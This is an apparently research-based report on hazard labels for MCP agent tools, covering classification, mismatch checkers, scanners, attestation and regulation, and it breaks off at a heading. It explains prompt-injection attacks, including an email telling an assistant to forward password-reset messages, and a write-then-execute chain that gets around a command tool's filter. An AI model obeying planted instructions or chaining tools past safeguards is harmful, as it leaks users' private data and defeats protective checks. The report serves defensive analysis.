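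In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the source code changes such judgments. Their program rated tools from descriptions alone. People then rated the same tools twice, first from the descriptions and then with the source code as well. The ratings covered only exposure to prompt injection, not hazard in general. The table shows how often the program matched the people on the three questions they answered both times.

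| Question | People saw descriptions only | People also saw the code |
|---|---|---|
| Does outside text reach the model intact? | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Can the tool's output carry instructions? | 86.7% | 62.9% |
| Does the tool filter out planted instructions? | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Average | 82.5% | 66.4% |

The program's answers stayed the same, so the 16-point fall came entirely from people changing their minds. A tool's description usually covers what the tool does but not exactly what it returns. For example, a tool that seems to return a whole comment may return only the comment's number.

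The fall may be smaller for tools in general. Zhang and colleagues designed the program to flag anything plausible, and people rated only the 143 tools it flagged, out of 177. That sample contains a disproportionate number of false alarms, which the code would expose. Even so, the result suggests that a rating based on the description is good enough for a first draft but too unreliable for a binding class. The tool's author has the code and so can classify the tool more accurately, but also has more reason to understate the hazard.

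### What might a scheme look like?

The scheme below is illustrative and modeled on the GHS. Nobody has adopted or tested it, and its cut-offs are invented. Each class is a kind of hazard, and a tool can belong to several, as a chemical can be both flammable and toxic. Reach measures the size of a harm, so it is not a class. It helps set a tool's category within a class, as the lethal dose does for poisons.

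| Class | Category 1 (Danger) | Category 2 (Warning) | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | One call can erase or overwrite several items for good | One call can erase or overwrite one item for good, or any number that the user can restore for 30 days | Cannot erase or overwrite data |
| Private data | Returns passwords, private messages, or health, financial or location records | Returns other data that is not public | Returns only public data |
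| Payment | Can spend more than $100 in one call | Can spend up to $100 in one call | Cannot spend money |
| Sending | Can send text to anyone | Can send text only to recipients the user has approved | Cannot send text out |
| Outside content | Returns text that anyone could have written | Returns text only from people the user has approved | Returns no text by other people |

The assessor rates the worst call that the tool allows. A blank counts as category 1, in line with MCP's cautious defaults. Applied to the mail server, the scheme gives these results:

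| Class | search_mail | send_mail | delete_mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | None | None | 1 |
| Private data | 1 | None | None |
| Payment | None | None | None |
| Sending | None | 1 | None |
| Outside content | 1 | None | None |

Two honest authors should now give send_mail the same label, since neither has to decide whether sending a message "destroys" something. The delete_mail tool is in category 1 because it accepts a list of messages and erases them permanently. If it instead moved messages to a trash folder for 30 days, it would be in category 2.

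More surprisingly, search_mail has two category 1 labels here, although MCP's fields make it look like the safest of the three because it only reads. The labels make sense when an agent has other tools too.

Cut-offs also cause disputes. A mail company that keeps its trash for 29 days would object to the 30-day limit. Such disputes are tolerable because the chemical limits are also somewhat arbitrary, and anyone can count days, items and dollars. Deciding what counts as sending is harder. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any tool able to make a web request can send stolen data out in the request itself. On this view, a tool that fetches web pages belongs in category 1 for sending, although most tool authors would think of it as read-only.

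The strict reading is right for security, but it would put "Danger" on every web search, and users would soon stop noticing the label. A host could avoid this by using the sending class in its own rules and showing the user a warning only when those rules require one.

### Tools that can do anything

A shell, the tool that runs commands typed as text, can delete files, read saved passwords, place orders, post data to a website and download a stranger's instructions, so it gets category 1 in all five classes. The label is accurate but nearly useless, because it is the same whether the agent is listing a folder or wiping a disk.

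Such tools are widely used. In Stein's data, general-purpose servers, such as those that control a browser or run code, hold 14.3% of tools but account for 45.4% of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the 16 months. Users would therefore learn least from class labels about some of the tools that developers install most. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser can download either a necessary file or malware.

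A milder version of the problem affects any tool whose hazard depends on its arguments. Suppose the mail company replaces its three tools with one, manage_mail, which takes "search", "send" or "delete" as an argument. A tool's class depends on its worst possible call, so the host would have to treat every search as a possible deletion. The simplest remedy is for the tool's author to split it up again. A mandatory scheme would encourage this, because the separate search tool would not carry the data-loss label.

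The alternative is to label each call. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed that a host could send the intended arguments to the server before making a call and get back a description of that particular call. For manage_mail, the server could mark a search as read-only and a deletion as destructive. The Model Context Protocol's charter for the annotations group still lists as an open question whether annotations may change between calls.

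This would help with a tool like manage_mail, whose author knows what each action does. It would help much less with a shell, because a command can run any script, and no program can reliably predict what every other program will do. The host can check some arguments without the server. For example, if a payment tool has a field for the amount, the host can read it and apply the $100 limit itself.

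### When are tools dangerous only together?

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions planted in the material it reads. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions to collect private data and send it out, and the agent may follow them.

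With the mail server, for example, an attacker could email the user a message addressed to the assistant, asking it to forward any password reset emails to a certain address. When the user asks the agent to summarize new mail, search_mail returns both the attacker's message and the user's private ones, which the agent can then forward with send_mail. An agent with only search_mail could read the attacker's message but couldn't forward anything, and an agent with only send_mail would never see that message or have any mail to leak.

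Model Context Protocol's maintainers treat risk as a property of the session, meaning all the tools an agent has available at the time. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and a server's author doesn't know which others are installed. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code were enough for an attack.

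Under the mixture formula for chemicals, adding water to a poison can move it into a milder category. But adding tools to a session can only increase its hazard or leave it unchanged. If the user adds a calculator and a dictionary to search_mail and send_mail, the agent can still do everything it could do before. A closer chemical comparison is bleach and an acidic cleaner, which release chlorine gas when mixed. The formula does not predict the gas because it assumes that the ingredients don't react.

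The trifecta rarely appears in a single tool. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and, by running them, confirmed that 1,062 (8.7%) had at least one of three capabilities close to Willison's. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, but only two could do all three. These counts are probably low because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not get.

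An inspector who looked for the whole trifecta in one tool would therefore have flagged two of the 12,230 tools. But the confirmed tools can fill the three roles in about 38 million combinations (487 × 406 × 190). Many of these would make no sense, though nobody could review them all in advance.

The trifecta depends only on whether each of its three roles is filled, so a host that knows which roles each tool fills can check a session instantly. The illustrative scheme provides this information through its classes for private data, outside content and sending. MCP's current fields do not, because none of them marks tools that read private data.

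The host's next step is less clear. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a two-color scheme by Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and the agent avoids mixing the colors. Under this scheme, search_mail would be red and send_mail blue, so a strict ban on mixing them would stop an agent from reading an email and answering it, which is much of what people want from a mail agent.

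A softer rule, which Model Context Protocol's maintainers quote from a comment on Willison's newsletter, takes effect only after the agent has read untrusted content. After that, the host either blocks any tool that could send data out or asks the user before running it. For a mail agent, the rule would take effect with the first search, so the user would have to approve every message it sent. That is tolerable for someone who sends ten emails a day. But for a programmer whose agent reads one web page and then runs hundreds of shell commands, it would bring back the constant approval requests that people learn to click through.

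### Chains that get around a tool's own safeguards

Some combinations of tools are dangerous even when no private data is involved. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as deleting files. The second tool checks only the command's text, so an agent can write the forbidden command into a file with the first tool and then run the file with the second.

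Zha and colleagues searched for such chains with a program that analyzed the code of 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports of possible security flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) needed a sequence of two to four tools. The reports are unconfirmed, so the 31% does not show how common such flaws are.

A smaller check is more informative. The researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, matched to the full set's mix of sources and programming languages, and tried to reproduce every report by hand. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chains, which came from nine servers. Running only the last tool in each chain did not produce the harmful effect in any of the 19 cases. So at least 9% of the sampled servers had a flaw that testing the last tool alone did not reproduce. The share of sessions at risk could be higher, because the program considered only chains within a single server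 and users combine several.

The criteria for a hazard class should therefore give a tool little credit for safeguards that another tool can bypass. The command tool's refusal to delete files, for example, would not justify a milder class if the agent could also write files.

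## How could a tool's label be checked against what the tool does?

A hazard class based on a tool's description may be wrong if the description does not match the code. An automated check of 17,030 tools on Python servers found a mismatch in 11% of them. A checker can look for mismatches by reading the code or by running the tool in a sandbox. A host can also restrict a tool so that its label has to be true, or rely on attestation, in which someone the host trusts signs a statement about the tool. All four methods miss some false labels, and a result can go out of date as soon as the author changes the tool.

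### What counts as a mismatch?

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* gives a formal definition. The claimed function of a tool is what its name, description and argument schema promise, and the actual function is what the code does. The tool also has claimed and actual effects on its surroundings, such as writing files or sending data. It is inconsistent if

claimed function ≠ actual function, or some actual effect is not among the claimed effects

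Under the second condition, a tool is inconsistent if it changes a file without disclosing the change, but not if it warns of a change it never makes. This suits hazard labels, because understating a hazard is more dangerous than overstating one.

The researchers distinguish seven kinds of mismatch. The table applies them to a search_mail tool described as searching the mailbox. For each kind, the last column shows how many of 40 constructed examples the researchers' program, DCIChecker, caught.

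| Kind of mismatch | What could be wrong with search_mail | Caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | It also searches the user's cloud drive | 38 |
| Overclaimed function | It promises to search archived mail but can't | 40 |
| Wrong function | It deletes messages instead of finding them | 40 |
| Ambiguous description | The description is only "Process mail" | 26 |
| Undeclared heavy use of resources | It first copies the whole mailbox to disk | 40 |
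| Undeclared change | It marks every message it finds as read | 39 |
| Undeclared data leak | It sends the search terms to an analytics company | 40 |

### Asking a model the same question in two ways

DCIChecker reads code without running it. It collects the function that starts the tool and any functions by the same author that it calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that can affect the outside world, such as web requests and file deletions. It then has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the tool's description with the code.

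Models tend to go along with the way a question is framed, so the program prompts the model twice, first to look for descriptions that match their code and then to look for mismatches. If the two answers agree, including on the kind of mismatch, the program accepts them. Otherwise, it sends a third prompt that includes both arguments and requests a verdict.

The researchers tested this on 560 pairs of descriptions and code, half of them consistent. The first prompt alone caught 91.8% of the mismatches with almost no false alarms. The second caught 99.3%, but 22% of its alarms were false. The full method caught 93.9%, and only 1.5% of its alarms were false.

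The wording of the question mattered more with real tools than with the constructed pairs. On 400 real tools, the first prompt alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The program needed the third prompt in 38% of cases, compared with 13% for the constructed pairs. An auditor who simply asked a model whether a label fits the code would probably miss many false labels.

### How common are mismatches?

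The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. The program flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, which is 11.2% of the tools it could check and 9.93% of all tools. It flagged at least one tool on 775 servers (35%).

Many of these mismatches do not concern hazards. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a tool described as doing something its code could not do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those the program checked. But a missing feature is dangerous when it is a safeguard. The description of one tool for submitting orders to a trading exchange said the user had to approve each order, but the code submitted orders without approval.

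Another tool's description was "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (recognizing the text in an image), but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. A user might choose this tool for a confidential contract because the conversion seemed to be local. A person filling in MCP's openWorldHint from the description would write "false", but would change it to "true" after reading the code.

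183 servers (8%) accounted for 60% of the tools flagged for mismatches. The same kind of mismatch tended to recur within a server, perhaps because its tools were built with the same templates and habits. One bad result would therefore be a good reason to inspect the server's other tools.

The study compared tools' descriptions with their code and did not check MCP's annotation fields, so it does not show how often a readOnlyHint is false. The same method should work for hints, and "does this code delete anything?" is a narrower question than "does this description fit?". The method would not work on code that the checker cannot see, and what some code does depends on settings that exist only when it runs.

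An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered more servers in less detail. Its program used a language model to list the functions in each server's code and those in its documentation, then measured what share of the code's functions the documentation covered. For 1,393 of 10,240 servers (about 13.6%), that share was below 80%. One server's documentation presented its GitHub integration as read-only, but the code included a function that changes user information. Another server provided access to a stockbroker's system, but its documentation didn't mention that the server could place and cancel orders.

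The share of servers with full coverage fell from 53.5% among those with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29.1% among those with 1,000 to 9,999. But severe mismatches were rarer among more popular servers, and none of the 19 servers with 10,000 stars or more had one.

The 13.6% and the 11.2% are not directly comparable, because one is a share of servers and the other a share of tools, and because this program deliberately ignored overclaims. It probably also missed many mismatches. A version rebuilt from its published description for the DCIChecker paper caught 90 of 197 inconsistent tools.

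### How many alarms are false?

To test DCIChecker's results, the researchers drew 200 tools at random from those it had flagged and 200 from those it had cleared. Two researchers judged each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, so about 4% of the program's alarms on real tools were false. Five of the cleared tools were inconsistent.

The same sample overstates how well the program finds mismatches. The program caught 192 of the sample's 197 inconsistent tools, or 97%, but half the sample came from flagged tools, which are only 11% of the whole collection. If 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it cleared are inconsistent, it missed about 380 mismatches and caught about 1,830, or 83%. That estimate rests on only five misses, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

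The 4% also depends on how common mismatches are. Let b be the share of tools that are bad, c the share of bad tools that the program catches, and f the share of good tools that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are false = f × (1 − b) / [f × (1 − b) + c × b]

The 560 constructed pairs provide c and f because the researchers fixed the numbers of good and bad pairs in advance. The program caught 263 of 280 bad pairs (c = 93.9%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 280 good ones (f = 1.4%). The table applies these rates to 10,000 tools.

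| Share of tools that are bad | Bad tools caught | Good tools flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 939 | 129 | 12% |
| 1% | 94 | 141 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 143 | 94% |

The program is equally accurate in all three rows. But as good tools increasingly outnumber bad ones, even a small error rate among the good tools eventually produces more false alarms than correct ones.

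The estimate of f is uncertain because it rests on only four false alarms. Applying the results from the 400 real tools to the whole collection gives a lower rate, about 0.5%, and reduces the 60% in the second row to about 38%. Either way, the hazards that matter most are probably rare. About 2.8% of tools had undeclared side effects of any kind, and delete tools that their authors marked as read-only must be rarer still. An alarm about such a tool is a good reason for a person to look at the code, but not for a registry to remove the tool automatically.

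### Why most scanners do worse

Security companies and researchers already offer scanners for MCP servers, and most of these scanners look for general signs of danger. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners reported risks on 96.89% of servers. A warning on nearly every server cannot help a user choose between them. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

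A code scanner's accuracy depends on the kind of fault it looks for. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns and then judged 294 of the findings by hand. When the scanner flagged a software dependency for having no fixed version, it was right 93% of the time, since that fault is visible in a single line. When it flagged a command injection, in which outside text ends up running as a command, it was right only 17% of the time, since confirming one requires following the text through the program. Many hazard labels are also hard to check from a single line, because a line that deletes a file may be removing the user's contract or the tool's own temporary copy.

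| Program | What it looks for | Findings checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Descriptions that do not match the code | 200 | 96% |
| Zha and colleagues' program | Security flaws, including chains of tools | 150 | 83% |
| Kraishan's scanner | Suspicious patterns in code | 294 | 56% |
| Existing scanners tested by Chen and colleagues | Security risks in general | A sample | Under 50% |

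The programs looked for different faults, so this comparison does not rank them, but it does suggest that a checker does better with a specific question and enough of the code to answer it. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that existing scanners mostly judge suspicious wording instead of what happens when a tool runs.

A scanner that reads only the tool list can be useless for detecting tampering. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner of this kind on sessions with tampered and untampered MCP servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered sessions and 16.3% of the untampered ones, so its alarms did not help tell them apart. Attackers could avoid detection by rewording their planted instructions or by changing only the code, which the scanner never read.

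Using several scanners doesn't settle whether a label is accurate either, because their results often differ. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446. A registry would block 39% of these skills if it acted on any scanner's flag, but fewer than 1% if it required flags from all three.

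### Running the tool in a sandbox

A test run can show what a tool does. To check delete_mail, a tester would fill a dummy mailbox with 100 messages, ask the tool to delete three, and compare the mailbox before and after. The tool's category depends on whether the three messages are in the trash or permanently deleted. The tester can check idempotentHint by repeating the call, and readOnlyHint by calling search_mail and looking for any change in the mailbox.

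Fewer than half of the servers in Afsar's random draw started without repairs or a password. Chen and colleagues got much further by using a team of AI agents to build servers from public code and to diagnose and repair the faults, which produced a collection of more than 37,288 servers that can run. Credentials remain an obstacle. Checking some of the reports that Zha and colleagues couldn't confirm required logins or storage services that were unavailable in the test.

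The tester also has to set up the sandbox before starting the server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that one popular scanner launches the server to inspect it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. Another scanner in the same study took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server. At that rate, scanning the 24,135 servers listed in the official registry in August 2026 once would cost about $12,000 and take about 4,000 hours of computer time, which many machines could share.

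A test can prove that a tool has a hazard but not that it has none. If a hazard appears in one call in a thousand, a tester who makes 100 calls has about a 90% chance of missing it. A dishonest author can also hide a hazard from testers, for instance by making the tool run safely until a certain date. Reading the code is more likely to reveal such a trick, so the two methods work best together.

Testers can't read a remote server's code. They can only send it requests, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) did with 640 live servers. They would see that a remote PDF converter returns the right text, but not whether it keeps a copy of the file.

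### Making the label true

If the host can block everything a label rules out, it doesn't need to discover what the tool might do. If it runs the "local" PDF converter in a sandbox without a network connection, the upload fails and the conversion stays local. A read-only credential likewise keeps search_mail from deleting anything. These restrictions work even if the tool's author hides the behavior from testers.

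A label would then work as a request for permissions. An author who wrote "read-only" would get a tool that can only read, and one who needed more access would have to declare it. Authors would have much less incentive to understate a hazard, because a tool with a label that understated its hazards would break.

Some labels make distinctions too fine for a sandbox to enforce. A sandbox can block the network or make a folder read-only, but it does not detect whether a permitted message contains a secret. A tool that needs to connect to one outside service could still misuse that connection. Hosts also cannot sandbox a remote server, though they can limit the credentials and data they send to it.

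### Why a check expires

A result is valid only for the version checked. Kraishan compared successive entries in the official registry for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

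Most silent changes are probably harmless, since even rewording a description counts as one. The more worrying finding is that 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved to a different internet host. Most of these were probably routine moves to a new provider, but a hostile takeover would look the same, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding from Kraishan's scanner, though careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the findings.

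The 51.1% figure leaves out the majority of servers, which had published only one version. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, 21% had changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, but the description changed in only 3.3%. Three quarters of the servers never changed their entry.

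These figures understate the problem because the registry does not record tool definitions. The author of the mail server could add a tool, or make delete_mail erase messages instead of moving them to the trash, without changing anything in the registry. With a local server, the user has a copy of the code, and the host can detect when a new version replaces it. The publisher of a remote server can change the code at any time without releasing a new version.

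### Proposals for labels that hosts can rely on

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing MCP's optional hints with required tags. Each server would have to state what its tools can do (such as read or write), whether the data is confidential, and whether the output is trustworthy. A program outside the model would check the tags before each call. It could block confidential data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a tag is "unsure". MCP's true-or-false fields do not allow that value.

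Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. The researchers built a formal model of the system and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when there were no rules on the tags. It found none after the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule the meeting and tell the participants.

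That guarantee depends on the tags being true. If the calendar server marks medical appointments as public, the rules let them through. Doshi and colleagues say companies can probably trust the tags on their own tools, but they accept that an open market would need something more, such as certification.

Attested admission instead addresses whether the host should use a server at all. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that the company Enclawed has built into its agent software. The server publishes a small signed document stating how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before using the server, the host checks that the signature is valid and was made with a key the host's operator has approved for that level of sensitivity. The operator also lists the tools that the agent may call on that server. For Google's Gmail server, the list includes searching mail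 and creating drafts. If the agent asks to delete everything, the host refuses without contacting Google.

In Metere's tests, a language model generated 27,025 distinct tool names meant to get past the list, such as permitted names with hidden characters added. The host refused them all. This is some evidence that the host is programmed correctly, but it is not surprising, because the host accepts only exact matches.

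A signature shows who vouched for a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. Metere says that the system cannot stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, so a tool for creating drafts could also send a copy of each draft to someone else. The system does not detect changes to a tool after admission, and Metere suggests separate monitoring for this. It gives the whole server one level instead of rating each tool, and it cannot yet revoke a document before the signer's key expires.

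The same technique could support hazard labels if an independent laboratory signed each label together with a hash of the code it had tested. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does, so a host could reject the label if it came with any other version. This would work for servers that users download. With a remote server, the host cannot see which code is running and would have to trust the publisher.

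The remaining proposal is to review tools again after they have been approved. Cisco AI Defense's *MCP scanner* documentation describes a check that compares a server's current tools with the last approved version. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that a move to a new host require the user's consent again.

Bharti worked out how an auditor with a limited budget should recheck descriptions in the registry. Checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had changed before. About half of all changes came from servers new to the registry. Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which happens about 39 times a day, and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. At $0.50 a check, a full pass every week would take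 about 2,700 checks a day and cost about $1,350 a day. A monthly pass would take about 630 checks a day and cost about $315.

An auditor who only reads descriptions, even every week, would miss a change to a tool's behavior that leaves its description the same. If the developer of delete_mail changed it from moving mail to the trash to erasing it permanently without editing the description, the auditor would have to read the new code or run the tool again to notice.

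## Who could require hazard labels on tools, and how would they enforce them?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States appears to require hazard labels on agent tools. The closest thing to a mandate is that OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to list an MCP server in their directories unless its tools carry the main hints. Those rules apply only to authors who want a listing, whereas the maker of a host can impose rules on every tool its users install. A legal duty would therefore work best if it applied mainly to host makers.

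### The protocol's maintainers

MCP's maintainers could make the hazard fields compulsory in the specification. The rule would apply to every tool author who follows the standard, in any country. The maintainers can't fine anyone, so they would depend on hosts to reject unlabeled tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has added required fields before. Since July 2026, according to its list of changes, a server has to state with each tool list how long the host may keep a copy. Every result also needs a field that shows whether it is complete. If an older server omits this field, the host must assume that the result is complete, so old servers keep working. A missing hazard label could be handled in a similar way, because MCP's cautious defaults would have the host treat the tool as destructive.

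Older servers would still weaken the rule. Each request now names its protocol version, so a host could require labels only from servers that use the newest version, but an author could then avoid the rule by not upgrading. Dhamsania warns that older servers may not have kept up with MCP's authentication rules, and many would probably miss a labeling rule too. The maintainers promise at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature. If they gave the same notice for this rule in the revision due in March 2027, hosts could start refusing unlabeled tools in spring 2028 at the earliest.

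The maintainers have not moved toward requiring labels and prefer to keep the annotations as hints. But Model Context Protocol lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic as participants in the annotations group, and all of them build both hosts and servers. These companies could require labels in their own products without changing the standard.

### Host makers

An MCP tool runs only when a host calls it, so a host maker can require labels from any author, including an anonymous one abroad. The host can hide an unlabeled tool or ask the user before each call. Either sanction takes effect immediately and needs no investigation.

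Few makers use this power. Most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined run tools without asking for confirmation. According to Anthropic's review criteria, Claude can run read-only tools without confirming each call and can require confirmation for destructive ones, but user, organization and conversation settings all affect this.

A host maker that acts alone also risks losing users. If one coding agent asks the user about every unlabeled tool and its rival doesn't, some people will switch to the rival. Most Claude Code users have already turned off at least some of these questions. A law that applied to all hosts would remove this disadvantage.

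Smith (2026) reports in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* that tool authors themselves can also require a person's approval before risky actions, using Anthropic's latest MCP features.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic demand of listed tools

Each company runs a directory of servers that work with its products. OpenAI lists them as plugins and Anthropic as connectors.

| Rule | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
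|---|---|---|
| Labels on every tool | readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint, each set to true or false | A title, and whichever of readOnlyHint and destructiveHint applies |
| One tool for many operations, such as manage_mail | Author must offer each operation as a separate tool | Author must separate reading from writing |
| Checks before listing | Automated checks and a review team | Automated scan, with staff tests for some connectors |
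| Checks after listing | Daily scan | Ongoing review |
| Tools that transfer money | Not allowed | Not allowed without written permission |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* define the hints more strictly than MCP does. They count irreversible sends as destructive, so send_mail's developer has to set destructiveHint to true, although MCP's definition suggests "false". Being able to undo an action is also not enough to justify "false" under the guidelines, so a delete_mail tool that moved messages to the trash would probably still count as destructive.

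The guidelines are looser about outside content. They let a tool confined to a private account set `openWorldHint` to false, so a host that relied on the label could miss a prompt injection in an email that `search_mail` returns.

Anthropic requires destructiveHint for tools that "modify or delete data", but it's debatable whether sending mail modifies anything. If send_mail has destructiveHint set to false, a host therefore can't tell whether the tool's author judged it harmless or followed a different definition. If every directory writes its own criteria, compulsory labels will become common, but they won't be comparable across directories.

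### How the directories enforce their rules

OpenAI verifies each publisher's identity. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer of an MCP server must also prove control of the server's web domain, let OpenAI scan the tools, and give the review team a test account if users have to sign in. The submission includes a video, five test cases in which the plugin should act, and three in which it should not.

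Anthropic scans a server automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector by default. It selects some especially useful connectors for a "Verified" review, in which staff test each tool. But the tools run the same way under either status, so a false readOnlyHint on an untested connector can remove a confirmation as easily as a true one on a tested connector.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject submissions over labels. In its answers to developers, Anthropic lists missing annotations as the most common problem, accounting for 30% of rejections. The April 2026 forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* quotes a notice in which OpenAI told a developer that some annotations did not appear to match the tool's behavior. So OpenAI sometimes checks that labels are accurate as well as present. No published study appears to have measured how many labels in either directory are false.

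OpenAI continues to scan plugins daily after listing them. If a scan flags a change to a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the definition that OpenAI approved earlier, and new tools stay unavailable until they pass. The author can fix the problem or appeal. These checks go further than anything in the official registry, but scanning definitions can't detect a change in a remote tool's code.

The strongest sanction in either directory is removal. Anthropic can also rely on a contract, because its directory terms have the developer warrant that the software complies with the directory's policy. The developer makes that promise to Anthropic, so a user who lost mail because of a false label would probably need some other ground to sue.

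The mandates apply only to tools in the directories. For private use, OpenAI tells developers to connect a custom server instead, and its *Plugin submission errors* confirms that public plugins must meet a higher standard than those a company installs in its own workspace. Anthropic's paying customers can also add custom connectors. Because of the ban on transferring money, many payment tools, which are among the most hazardous, will reach users by these other routes.

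### Registries and corporate buyers

The operators of the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry could require labels from everyone who lists a server there, but their moderation policy is permissive. They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they leave up servers with security vulnerabilities and advise users to assume little or no moderation. Even after removal, a server's record usually stays available with the status "deleted".

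Publishers to the Model Context Protocol registry have to prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain, but the registry leaves security scanning of the code to others. Its operators would have to collect tool definitions before they could require hazard labels. They expect narrower registries, such as GitHub's, to moderate more closely, and a labeling rule would be more likely there.

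Corporate buyers can require labels in their purchase contracts and refuse to install servers without them. They can enforce the requirement by withholding the sale, or by claiming damages if a label is false. This pressure works on commercial suppliers but not on volunteers, who sell nothing. MCP's maintainers report that companies want more annotations than it offers, so there is some demand. A supplier that labeled its tools for one large bank would have little reason to remove the labels for everyone else.

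### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers a product together with its remote data processing, according to the law firm CMS. The act would normally cover a mail server that a company sells for installation on a customer's computer, but it may not cover a remote server offered purely as an online service.

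According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), manufacturers must build security in from the design stage, fix vulnerabilities, and in most cases provide free security updates for at least five years. Most will assess their own products, but an independent body must check higher-risk ones, such as firewalls and smart cards. An ordinary mail server's author would probably assess it themselves, much as a supplier of cleaning fluid assesses its own product.

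| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2026 | The European Commission's target for having enough independent bodies in place |
| 11 December 2027 | The security requirements, documentation and CE marking apply in full |

Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also take products off the market.

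None of this amounts to a hazard label. The act covers security flaws, and a delete_mail tool that deletes exactly the messages specified in the model's call has no flaw. The closest provision, in an annex on information for users, requires manufacturers to describe foreseeable uses that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. A company could comply by adding a paragraph to a manual, which hosts won't read.

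The EU might still get labels without passing a new law. European standards bodies write detailed standards for the act, and a company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply. If such a standard included machine-readable hazard information, most companies would follow it to avoid having to prove compliance another way.

The act covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it generally does not apply to a volunteer who gives code away. Outside funding does not change this by itself, according to Sorena's guide to the act's recitals. Foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds a volunteer's server into a product it sells takes on the manufacturer's duties.

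### The EU AI Act and liability for software

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. An MCP server without a model inside would not normally count as an AI system, but it can become part of one. If a bank's agent assesses people's creditworthiness, for example, the law classes it as high-risk. Its provider must then arrange human oversight and have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools, covering the information the provider needs to comply.

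A bank could ask for hazard labels in that agreement, though the act doesn't mention them. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the agreement requirement. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, so no bank has to sign such an agreement yet.

Liability law may push tool authors to add labels sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets private individuals claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, and courts consider a product's labeling and instructions when deciding whether it was defective. A commercial author who failed to warn that delete_mail permanently erases messages could have to pay for the loss, even though no rule required a label. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied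 outside a commercial activity.

### American law and the work on standards

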